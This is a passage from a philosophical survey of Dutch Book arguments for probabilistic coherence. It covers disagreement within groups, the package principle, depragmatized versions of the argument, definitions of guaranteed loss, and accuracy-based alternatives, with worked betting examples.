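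If Alice expects the others to offer to sell whenever they see matching hats, she should hold back. The group then has an even chance of gaining 0.50 or making no sale, for an average gain of 0.25. If she offered too, the average would fall to 0. The others can reason the same way, so always offering to sell on seeing matching hats isn't a stable policy, but never offering is, and it prevents the bookie from completing his Dutch Book. Although Alice's credence is 0.5, she has no obligation to sell at 0.50, because her chance of being the one who sells depends on whether A is true.

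This defence works only when several people might make the second trade. Felix is the only person who can sell the bookie a bet for 0.40, so the defence doesn't apply to the book against the couple. Bovens and Rabinowicz still think that Christensen draws the wrong lesson from the couple's loss. A foolish rule might require everyone to have a credence of 0.9 in every tautology. Someone with a credence of 0.95 would break this rule, and a bookie could exploit her. That wouldn't vindicate the rule, but there would still be something wrong with her credence. Similarly, the couple's loss doesn't show that couples must agree, but it does indicate some defect. They suggest that the defect in Christensen's story is a lack of trust, because the husband thinks his wife is too pessimistic.

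The comparison with tautologies needs more support. We have independent grounds for thinking that 0.95 is the wrong credence in a tautology. If two sensible people can weigh the same forecast differently, we have no such grounds for faulting Nora or Felix, and Christensen is right that a certain loss can occur when nobody has made a mistake.

### A case for consensus without a bookie

Pettigrew's *Should we agree?* (2022) examines Consensus, the principle that a group is irrational unless a single coherent set of credences fits everything its members believe. A group can violate Consensus even if its members have no opinions about the same proposition. If one person has a credence of 0.6 in rain and another has 0.8 in "rain and wind", no coherent set contains both credences.

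Pettigrew explains why the Dutch Book theorem carries over to groups. The probability axioms require a person to have the same credence in equivalent propositions, meaning propositions that must be true or false together. Every proposition is equivalent to itself, so mathematically, Nora's and Felix's credences in rain are like one person's credences in two equivalent propositions. Anyone who accepts the bookie's case against the individual but rejects his case against the couple therefore needs a reason from outside the theorem.

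In the second part of *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew rejects the argument from sure loss, because a Dutch Book is only one series of decisions a person might face, and the same credences might do well enough in other decisions to make up for the loss. Pettigrew instead considers every decision that might arise and weights each by how likely it is. On some natural assumptions about those likelihoods, this way of valuing credences has the same mathematical properties as the squared-error score that penalized incoherent forecasters. So whenever a group violates Consensus, its members could adopt other credences that satisfy it and would give the group a higher expected total payoff, however the world turns out.

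Suppose Nora and Felix each decide daily whether to prepare for rain, at a random cost between 0 and 1, as in the earlier model. Someone with a credence of p in rain prepares whenever the cost is below p, so their average payoff is p − p²/2 on rainy days and −p²/2 on dry days.

| Credences in rain | Combined payoff if it rains | Combined payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nora 0.7, Felix 0.4 | 0.7750 | −0.3250 |
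| Both 0.55 | 0.7975 | −0.3025 |

If they agree, the couple gain 0.0225 a day whatever the weather, with no bookie involved. That is much less than the 0.30 the bookie takes from them in a single pair of bets.

However, the couple don't gain individually. If they both move to 0.55, Nora does worse on rainy days and Felix does worse on dry ones, so the result matters only to people who care about the total. The result also doesn't determine which credence they should share. By Nora's own credences, it would be best if she stayed at 0.7 and Felix joined her there.

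The calculation leaves out what people learn from acting on different opinions. Easwaran and Stern don't know how to weigh the arguments for coherence against those of philosophers of science who have defended diversity of opinion within groups as a way of discovering the truth.

### Is disagreement a fault?

Ryan Miller argues that there is no principled line between incoherence, Talbott's forgetting and disagreement, because each comes from an uncorrected error. His model is a puzzle from computer science in which generals besieging a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, but some are traitors who may send conflicting messages. If there are t traitors, the loyal generals can be sure of reaching agreement only if there are at least 3t + 1 generals in total. A faulty processor in a computer can cause the same problem by accident.

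Two diners who add up the same bill and get different totals are in a similar position. One of them has slipped, and with only two there is no majority to show which. The same is true of one person who adds it up twice and gets two answers. Miller thinks that incoherent credences come from slips of this kind as well, so anyone who counts incoherence against a person's rationality should also count changes over time and disagreements. This implies a very strict ideal, on which rational agents never make an undetected error and all start with the same credences before they see any evidence. Miller accepts that this isn't a standard for human beings. The practical advice for humans is only that partners who share a bank account shouldn't visit a bookie together if they think they disagree.

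But Nora may have seen a forecast that Felix missed. Then neither has made an error, and the bookie still collects his 0.30. Perfect agents would have to pool their evidence as well as avoid errors. Even if Nora and Felix have seen the same forecast, their disagreement need not involve an error unless there is a single correct set of prior probabilities, and defenders of reasonable disagreement deny that there is.

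### Hanson on middlemen and showing off

In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, Hanson (2001) uses groups to argue against the idea that fear of exploitation is a good reason to be rational. Hanson adds a third warning to those of the money pump and the Dutch Book, which is that a persuader can lead someone with contradictory beliefs to any conclusion, since anything follows from a contradiction.

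Each warning applies equally to groups. A trader can profit from differences in the members' tastes, a persuader can quote one of the group's authorities against another, and a bookie can profit by betting with both Nora and Felix. To be safe, the group would have to act as a single mind. It would do so if its members had already made every trade and bet they wanted with one another, because the odds inside the group would then be coherent, leaving outsiders nothing to exploit.

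Few groups go to such lengths, and Hanson thinks they are right not to. Finding a partner and enforcing a bargain can cost more than the bargain is worth. An outsider who can do this more cheaply makes a profit and typically leaves the members better off, which is why many towns try hard to attract such businesses. The outsider's trade also evens out the differences that made it profitable, so exploitation makes the group behave *more* like one rational agent. Hanson concludes that avoiding exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational.

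This might not apply to individuals if the parts of one brain could coordinate with much less effort than the members of a group. Hanson doubts that they can. Putting an abstract thought into words may take nearly as much effort for oneself as for someone else, people deceive themselves, and others often notice our inconsistencies before we do.

Hanson also questions the boundary between one person and the next. Philosophers usually expect a person to keep the same prior, the credences they bring to the evidence, throughout life. But a mother and child also form a continuous causal chain, so if everyone in such a chain must share a prior, so must two siblings, and eventually everyone with a common ancestor. The obvious objection is that the chain breaks at birth, since babies don't start out with their mothers' opinions. Hanson replies that adults forget things too, and that it isn't clear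 why the amount of forgetting should matter. On Easwaran and Stern's account, the amount matters because people who remember less of what they once thought are less able to coordinate with their earlier selves.

The claim that groups gain from middlemen is much more convincing for goods than for bets. Suppose a middleman sells Nora a bet on rain for 0.65 and buys one from Felix for 0.45. Each expects to gain 0.05 by their own credences. Yet together they are certain to lose 0.20, and if the true chance of rain is 0.55, each loses 0.10 on average. A farmer and a baker who trade through a merchant can both end up with something they prefer, whereas Nora and Felix both expect to gain only because they disagree about the chance of rain, and at least one of them is wrong about it.

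If a group's members share an account, the middleman doesn't benefit them, and a bookie usually doesn't benefit a single incoherent person either. So the comparison with groups doesn't show that individuals should welcome a bookie. At most it shows that some incoherence isn't worth the effort of removing. That limits the bookie's importance, but avoiding him can still be a reason to be coherent.

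Hanson also offers another explanation of why people prize consistency in individuals. Much human thinking may have evolved to impress potential mates. If weaker minds find consistency harder, and if inconsistencies are easier to spot than other mental flaws, people will care more about appearing consistent than the other benefits of consistency justify. Someone without a strong mind could still appear consistent by having few opinions or copying other people's, and very unusual opinions are hard to check. So Hanson expects people to hold opinions on many subjects, and to differ from their neighbours somewhat but not too much.

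The essay gives no data for this. Coherent credences seem a poor signal, because incoherence is hard to notice and may not indicate how much a person knows. Signalling could more easily explain why flat contradictions embarrass people.

People also complain about inconsistency in groups that present themselves as a single party. If a bank promises a customer a refund by phone and then refuses it by letter, the customer will be annoyed. A bank has no genes, so the customer can't be reacting to what inconsistency reveals about them. McGeer and Zawidzki's idea that people want others to be predictable explains both this complaint and the demand for consistency in individuals.

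### Why stop at the single person?

The bookie reading needs a reason to add up Nora's own bets while keeping hers separate from Felix's. Nora and Felix may share a purse, and one person may manage several, so the reason can't simply be that each person has one purse. Suppose a trustee manages money for two clients and has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. She buys a bet on rain for one client at 0.60 and a bet on no rain for the other at 0.50. Together the clients are certain to lose 0.10, but neither client is certain to lose, and the trustee loses nothing. Her credences are as incoherent as they would be if she were betting her own money. Anyone who thinks she has made a mistake must therefore explain it without appealing to a certain loss from any one purse.

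A community that wants to protect its common funds should punish disagreement at least as severely as incoherence, because Nora and Felix's disagreement exposes it to a larger loss than the trustee's incoherence does. Pettigrew observes that authoritarian states often use schools and the media to push people towards consensus. A less drastic method would be to let one treasurer place all the bets, so that nobody else's credences, coherent or not, would affect the fund.

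The community could answer that it holds individuals responsible because a person can usually fix their own contradictions but can't settle a disagreement alone. This explains why the demand for coherence usually falls on individuals, but not why it should extend to all their beliefs. Easwaran and Stern borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that the main street of his town ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used his belief about the street to get around town and his belief about the railway to travel to other cities, so the contradiction did him no practical harm. Easwaran and Stern suggest that any rational pressure on him to remove it may be weak or absent. Probabilism still requires all his credences to fit together, even if he never uses them for the same purpose.

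## Can the argument stand without any enforcer?

The trustee who bet her clients' money had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, but she lost none of her own money. If she still made a mistake, it can't be that she lost money. On the depragmatized reading, her credences were already faulty before anyone offered a bet, and the Dutch Book only illustrates the fault.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, treats the bookie as a character in a drama. He thinks critics who object that cunning bookies are rare, or that people can refuse to bet, are criticizing the details of the drama and missing the fault it illustrates. Defenders of this reading still have to explain what that fault is, and they have given several answers.

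### One bet at two prices

Brian Skyrms took from Ramsey the idea that the laws of probability are conditions for the "consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". Armendt builds on this, saying that an incoherent person has "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving two different values to the same thing at the same time.

In the earlier football example, a fan has a credence of 0.3 in a home win (A), 0.4 in a draw (B) and 0.6 in "A or B". The table shows what each unit bet pays.

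| What happens | Bet on A | Bet on B | Both bets | Bet on "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Draw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Away win | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fan's price | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The last two columns show the same payoff in every row, so owning both bets is the same as owning the single bet on "A or B". Yet the fan values the two bets together at 0.70 and the single bet at 0.60. The bookie sells her the two bets at the higher price and buys the single bet from her at the lower one, but her prices conflict whether or not he trades with her.

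Armendt extends the diagnosis to tautologies. A bet that pays 1 if a tautology is true is as good as a gift of 1, so someone with a credence of 0.9 in the tautology undervalues the gift when it comes as a bet.

He doesn't claim that this fault outweighs everything else. If somebody offered a large reward for being inconsistent, the offer might be worth accepting. That would show that a rational choice can lead to an irrational belief. Similarly, Christensen's Thought Police give people a reason to be coherent, but their threats have nothing to do with what is wrong with incoherence.

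But not every incoherent person gives the same thing two values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard that it has been proved, and who values a unit bet on it at 0.90. Since the theorem is a necessary truth, the bet is certain to pay 1, but they have no way of seeing this, and they have given the bet only one value.

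### The package principle

Even in the football example, the figure of 0.70 needs defending. The fan's credences give her a price for each bet taken alone, and it is a further step to say that she values the two together at the sum of those prices. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that she might not. Armendt sets out the problem with an equation, in which V stands for the value she places on a bet:

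V(bet on A) + V(bet on B) = V(both bets) = V(bet on "A or B").

The second equality is hard to dispute, because the two bets together are the same thing as the bet on "A or B". The first equality is the package principle, that the pair is worth the sum of what the two bets are worth separately. Without that principle, the fan can value the separate bets at 0.30 and 0.40, the pair at 0.60, and the bet on "A or B" also at 0.60. Her credences still break the additivity axiom, but she no longer gives the same thing two different values.

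Pruss (2019) brings out the difference by distinguishing two ways of valuing a wager. The direct way multiplies each payoff by the credence in the event that triggers it and adds the results. For the pair of bets, this gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The indirect way first works out the total payoff in each case. The pair pays 1 if "A or B" is true and nothing otherwise, so its value is the fan's credence in "A or B", which is 0.6.

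The two methods always agree for a coherent person. The usual proof of the Dutch Book theorem assumes that an incoherent person uses the direct method. If the fan uses the indirect method, the bookie can sell her the bet on A for 0.30, but the bet on B then adds only 0.30 to the value of what she holds, so she refuses to pay 0.40 for it and the bookie can't complete his book.

In "Safeguards of a Disunified Mind" (2014), Rabinowicz suggests more generally that Dutch Books and money pumps both involve a victim who decides on each offer separately instead of considering them all together.

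Armendt defends the package principle by looking at why anyone would break it. In his example, which is much like the earlier one of the man who needed his bus fare, someone will take either of two bets but not both, because losing both would mean having to walk. He says that dollars don't measure everything at stake, so the payoffs should be in units that also count the value of the ride and the walk.

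A person might still refuse both bets because two losses seem more than twice as bad as one. But then they should also dislike doubling the stake on a single bet, and the Dutch Book argument already assumes that a person's betting quotient stays the same when the stake changes. So Armendt thinks the usual objections to the package principle are really objections to that assumption and to the idea of representing a belief by a betting quotient.

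This reply doesn't work against the fan who uses the indirect method. She has no special dislike of large losses, and would happily double the stake of a bet on A and pay 0.60 instead of 0.30. She values the pair at less than the sum of its parts only because of her credences. It does seem odd that she would pay 0.40 for an extra 1 if there is a draw, and only 0.30 for it if she already stands to win 1 from a home win. But calling this inconsistent assumes the package principle.

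Armendt also admits that his reply covers only people who value a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts. Some people value the pair at more than that sum. For example, they might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks.

Defenders of probabilism could give up the Dutch Book argument and rely on theorems like Savage's, which derive a person's probabilities from their preferences. In those theories the values of bets do add up. But Armendt points out that their designers chose some of the axioms partly to get that result. Richard Jeffrey admitted of one of his, "The axiom is there because we need it". Skyrms therefore thinks a serious critic of Dutch Book arguments must also question utility theory. That makes the package principle harder to reject but doesn't prove it.

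### Credences that justify odds

In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), Christensen rejects the idea that the underlying fault lies in how people value bets. He imagines beings that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it would never value a bet.

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identified a person's credence with the odds that person regards as fair. The earlier example of Maria shows that this is too strong. She has a credence of 0.7 in a formula that she knows is either a tautology or a contradiction, so she knows that 0.70 can't be the fair price for a bet on it. Christensen makes the weaker claim that a credence *sanctions* certain odds as fair. Other things being equal, the credence gives the person some justification for regarding those odds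 as fair, whether or not the person does so.

Patrick Maher objected that the argument depends on what "other things being equal" covers. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) responds by restricting the argument to a "simple agent", who values money in proportion to its amount and cares about nothing else. The revised argument has four premises.

1. If an agent's credences break the axioms, there is a set of bets at matching odds that is certain to lose money.
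2. A simple agent's credences sanction bets at those odds as fair.
3. For a simple agent, odds that allow such a set of bets are defective.
4. If a simple agent's credences sanction defective odds, the credences are defective too.

The restriction removes what Christensen calls value interference. A roast duck is worth less to someone who already has one, so two bets that pay in ducks might each be fair but a bad deal together. The simple agent values the millionth dollar as much as the first.

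Christensen then extends the conclusion to everyone. He sees no reason to think that a fault in the simple agent's beliefs would disappear if someone who also cared about ducks held the same beliefs.

The football fan creates a problem for the fourth premise. She can be a simple agent and still value the pair of bets at 0.60, because her reason has nothing to do with how she values money. Christensen considers a similar case, an agent with credences of 1/3 in a proposition and 1/3 in its negation. He says the fourth premise rests on a general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which people can have without accepting the additivity axiom. He may be right, but someone who doubts additivity can share that intuition and still ask why the prices those beliefs justify have to add up.

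### Does "fair" bring betting back in?

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that Christensen has only hidden the practical side of the argument. A credence of 0.6 in rain doesn't make any price fair for someone who doesn't want money. So the fault might lie in the combination of the simple agent's credences and preferences, and the same credences might be harmless in someone with different preferences.

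Christensen regards the preferences as a diagnostic tool. A doctor may need a dye to see a blocked artery on a scan, but the dye doesn't cause the blockage. This is a fair reply if there are other grounds for thinking the beliefs are at fault. His example of beings without preferences provides some, but then our intuition about those beings supports the conclusion directly, without a bookie or a bet.

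*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* raises a different difficulty, about how strong the link between credences and bets has to be. Suppose credences only make certain bets very likely. Someone has 1,000 credences that together expose them to a sure loss, and each has an independent 99% chance of leading to the matching bet. The chance that the person will make all 1,000 bets is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

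Suppose instead that people *ought* to bet in line with their credences. Joachim, who is more confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist than that she is an astrophysicist, would then be obliged to make a losing pair of bets. But if the argument shows that his credences are irrational, he ought to correct them before betting. So he was never obliged to make those bets, which undermines the premise that he ought to bet in line with the credences he has.

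Christensen's original proposal is closest to a weaker link between credences and bets, in which each credence gives only some reason to bet. But reasonable beliefs can give someone reasons to make two trades that together lose money. For example, someone might reasonably believe that a car is two years old and that it has done 200,000 miles. The first belief is a reason to buy it for £5,000, and the second is a reason to sell it for £500. Acting on both reasons would lose £4,500.

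Christensen could reply that the two beliefs about the car are separate pieces of evidence about its value, whereas a credence of 0.6 in rain is supposed to be the person's overall view of whether it will rain. But the trustee also has a credence of 0.5 in no rain, which Hedden argued bears on whether 0.60 is a fair price, so her overall view of the weather may not justify any single price.

### Schwarz's two agents

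Schwarz tries to show more carefully that the fault must lie in the beliefs. Let X be anyone whose credences break the axioms, however X feels about money. Schwarz imagines another agent, Y, who doesn't have to exist. Y has exactly the same credences as X but cares only about the money from the deal currently on offer. Y always maximizes expected utility and faces a series of offers that make up a Dutch Book.

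The argument has five premises.

1. If credences that don't change when the person makes bets should obey the axioms, then all the person's credences should.
2. If X's beliefs are rational, so are Y's.
3. It is irrational for Y to make choices that add up to a sure loss that Y could have avoided.
4. If someone makes irrational choices, then either their beliefs or their desires are irrational, or they aren't maximizing expected utility.
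5. Y's desires are not irrational.

Y takes the bets and is certain to lose, which is irrational according to the third premise. Since Y maximizes expected utility and has acceptable desires, the irrationality must come from Y's beliefs. X has the same beliefs, so X is irrational too.

The first premise deals with credences such as the one in "I will buy no bets today", which drops sharply when the person buys a bet. Jeffrey argued similarly about bets that nobody can settle. He thought the laws of probability should be the same for distant planets as for ball games, so a proof that covers ball games would be enough. The second premise expresses the idea that whether a belief is justified doesn't depend on what the believer wants. Schwarz finds this premise fairly convincing, and it is more plausible than the claim that everyone values money in the same way.

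He is less happy with the third premise. Y cares only about the deal on offer, so Y will buy the bets on A and on B and sell the bet on "A or B" without thinking about the total. An overall loss of 0.10 doesn't frustrate anything Y wants. If Y did care about the total, losing money for certain would clearly be irrational, but Y would no longer have to accept each bet separately. Schwarz avoids the package principle by giving Y unusual desires, but those desires make it unclear why the sure loss matters.

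### Loss under every interpretation

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) starts from ordinary logic instead of preferences. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. "All pencils are fish" is false, but it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. No reinterpretation could make both "all pencils are fish" and "some pencil is not a fish" true.

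Mahtani applies the same test to credences. A person is incoherent if they would accept, as fair, bets that together lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved. The trustee's credences fail this test. Whatever "rain" means, exactly one of "it will rain" and "it will not rain" is true, so anyone who pays 1.10 in total for a bet on each gets back only 1.

Mahtani's test is meant to exclude some Dutch Books that can be made against people who don't seem incoherent. Charlotte, for example, has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city. Like most people, she isn't certain how confident she is, and she has a credence of 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookie pays her 0.80 for a bet that pays 1 if her credence is 0.75. It is, so she loses 0.20. Anyone who knew her credences could have predicted the loss, but Mahtani doesn't think this makes Charlotte incoherent.

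Under the new definition, Charlotte is safe from a Dutch Book, because she loses money on the actual meaning of "credence" but not on every possible meaning. If the word meant half of what it actually means, the figure for her belief about London would be 0.375. The claim she bet on would then be false, and she would keep the 0.80.

Pust (2021), in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, argues that Mahtani's definition counts too few people as incoherent. Rational people should be certain that if Anna is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cora, then Anna is taller than Cora, but this is not a truth of standard logic. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that both premises are true but only 0.2 that the conclusion is. A bookie can sell them a bet that both premises are true for 0.40 and buy one on the conclusion for 0.20, so they are certain to lose at least 0.20. But if "taller than" meant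 "sitting next to", the premises could be true and the conclusion false, and they would gain 0.80. Mahtani's definition therefore doesn't count them as incoherent.

Pust also doubts that the test saves Charlotte. Some logics treat "my" and "now" as logical terms with fixed meanings, and there are also logics of credence. If these systems count as part of logic, the bookie can tell from the form of Charlotte's claim that it is about her own current credence, and her bet loses after all. So Mahtani's definition depends on which words count as logical, and logicians disagree about that.

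### What counts as a guaranteed loss?

Mahtani later came to doubt the whole approach. *Dutch book and accuracy theorems* (Mahtani 2020) points out that "guaranteed to lose" can mean many things, and that who counts as irrational depends on the meaning chosen.

George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair. According to the standard view of names, Orwell is Blair in every possible world where he exists. If a guaranteed loss is a loss in every possible world, a bookie can therefore exploit anyone who isn't certain that Orwell was Blair, even someone who has never heard that he was. If a guaranteed loss is only a loss in every world where people have their actual credences, Charlotte is open to a Dutch Book again. If it is only a loss in the actual world, so is everyone who is uncertain of even one truth.

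*Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* considers three ways of getting from these different meanings to a conclusion about rationality.

One way to handle the different meanings of "open to a Dutch Book" is to combine them. But nearly everyone would count as irrational if one meaning were enough, and nobody would if all were required. Another is to accept every meaning and give "irrational" a separate sense for each, which would leave the word with little content. The last is to choose one meaning as correct, which Mahtani thinks philosophers can do only by checking which one applies to the people they already consider irrational. Someone who doubts that those people are irrational can then reject the choice. Mahtani concludes that neither Dutch Book theorems nor the similar theorems about accuracy can justify any principle of rationality.

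A defender can reply that much of this disagreement doesn't affect the simplest cases. The trustee loses 0.10 under every meaning just described, unless it can both rain and not rain. A defender can rule that out by assuming only that she understands the word "not", without assuming that she is irrational. But this reply doesn't help with Orwell and Blair, or with a formula as long as Maria's, and probabilism is supposed to cover those too.

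List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, suggests a way to decide which possibilities count. He is responding to Mahtani's book *The objects of credence*, about credences that depend on how people think of a thing, but his proposal also applies here. He starts with the sets of statements that a person finds *tenable*, meaning the person can't currently rule them out. He then builds "worlds" from the largest tenable sets, which contain either each statement or its negation, but never both. Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms over these worlds.

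Someone who has never heard that Orwell was Blair can then coherently have a credence of 0.8 that Orwell is a writer and 0.1 that Blair is. Maria can have a credence of 0.7 in her formula and 0.3 in its negation, because she can't rule out either. The trustee is still incoherent, since exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" is true in each of her worlds.

The football fan is a harder case. List's basic conditions require only that a statement and its negation exclude each other. If the fan hasn't noticed that a home win makes "home win or draw" true, her credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 can count as coherent too. This is a believable account of ignorance, but it makes coherence much easier for people who notice less.

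### From bad choices to bad credences

Pettigrew accepts that it is irrational to choose a "dominated" option, meaning one that is certain to turn out worse than another available option. But *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* denies that it is automatically irrational to have credences that would lead someone to choose a dominated option. Those credences might do well in other decisions, as noted earlier, and other credences might be worse, for example because they avoid a small sure loss but risk a large one. To show that a set of credences is irrational, one needs to find other credences that are certain to serve the person better overall.

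Pettigrew's new argument is meant to stand without an enforcer. It uses the same method as the case for consensus. This method values a credence by the average payoff from the choices it leads to, weighting each possible decision by how likely it is. A credence in rain has one value if it rains and another if it doesn't.

These values form a strictly proper score, meaning that anyone with credence p in rain expects p to do better than any other credence. In each decision, p leads to the choice with the highest expected payoff according to p. Any other credence sometimes leads to a worse choice by that standard, as long as there is some chance of facing a decision in which the two credences favour different options.

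The value of a set of credences is the sum of the separate values. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that with any score of this kind, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that does better however the world turns out, while no coherent set has an alternative that always does at least as well. In the earlier model of preparing for rain or dry weather, for example, credences of 0.55 and 0.45 do better on average than 0.6 and 0.5, whether or not it rains.

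This answers the complaint that a Dutch Book is only one unlikely series of decisions, but the new argument relies on further assumptions. It adds up the values of separate credences, which Pettigrew hopes to avoid but hasn't yet managed to. It also assumes that the chance of facing each decision is the same whether or not it rains, which may be false if street sellers offer umbrellas mainly when rain is coming. Like the standard argument, it weights the possibility of no rain by 1 − p, even for people like the trustee whose credence in no rain is not 1 − p. And it gives no reason to be coherent about propositions that will never affect a decision. The argument replaces the bookie with ordinary choices, so it still depends on what people's credences lead them to do.

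### Accuracy instead of bets

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed an argument that involves no choices. It assumes that credences should be as close to the truth as possible, and its proponents usually measure inaccuracy by Brier's squared error.

Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a tautology has a squared error of 0.01. Raising the credence to 1 would reduce the error to zero, and they can know this without learning anything about the world. Likewise, the trustee would be closer to the truth in any weather with credences of 0.55 and 0.45. Squared error is a strictly proper score, so by the theorem of Predd and colleagues, every incoherent set of credences can be improved in this way and no coherent set can. This argument doesn't require anyone to offer a bet, value money or combine several bets into a package.

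Joyce's argument depends on an assumption about how to measure accuracy, because the result fails for some measures, such as absolute error. It usually assumes that the inaccuracy of a set of credences is the sum of the inaccuracies of its members, which resembles the package principle. Mahtani's objection also applies, because "more accurate in every case" is as open to interpretation as "certain to lose".

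The argument also works only if accuracy outweighs whatever else makes a credence good, and Mahtani notes that other virtues may compete with it. Fit with the evidence is an obvious one. Suppose the trustee's only evidence about the weather is a reliable forecast that gives a 60% chance of rain. Coherent credences are certain to be more accurate than hers only if the credence in rain is between about 0.547 and 0.552, which doesn't match the forecast. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain do match it, but if it stays dry they are less accurate than hers, with a total squared error of 0.72 compared with 0.61.

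The trustee should presumably adopt 0.6 and 0.4 anyway, because the forecast supports them. But then her reason for changing her credences is the evidence, not the fact that some other pair was certain to be more accurate.
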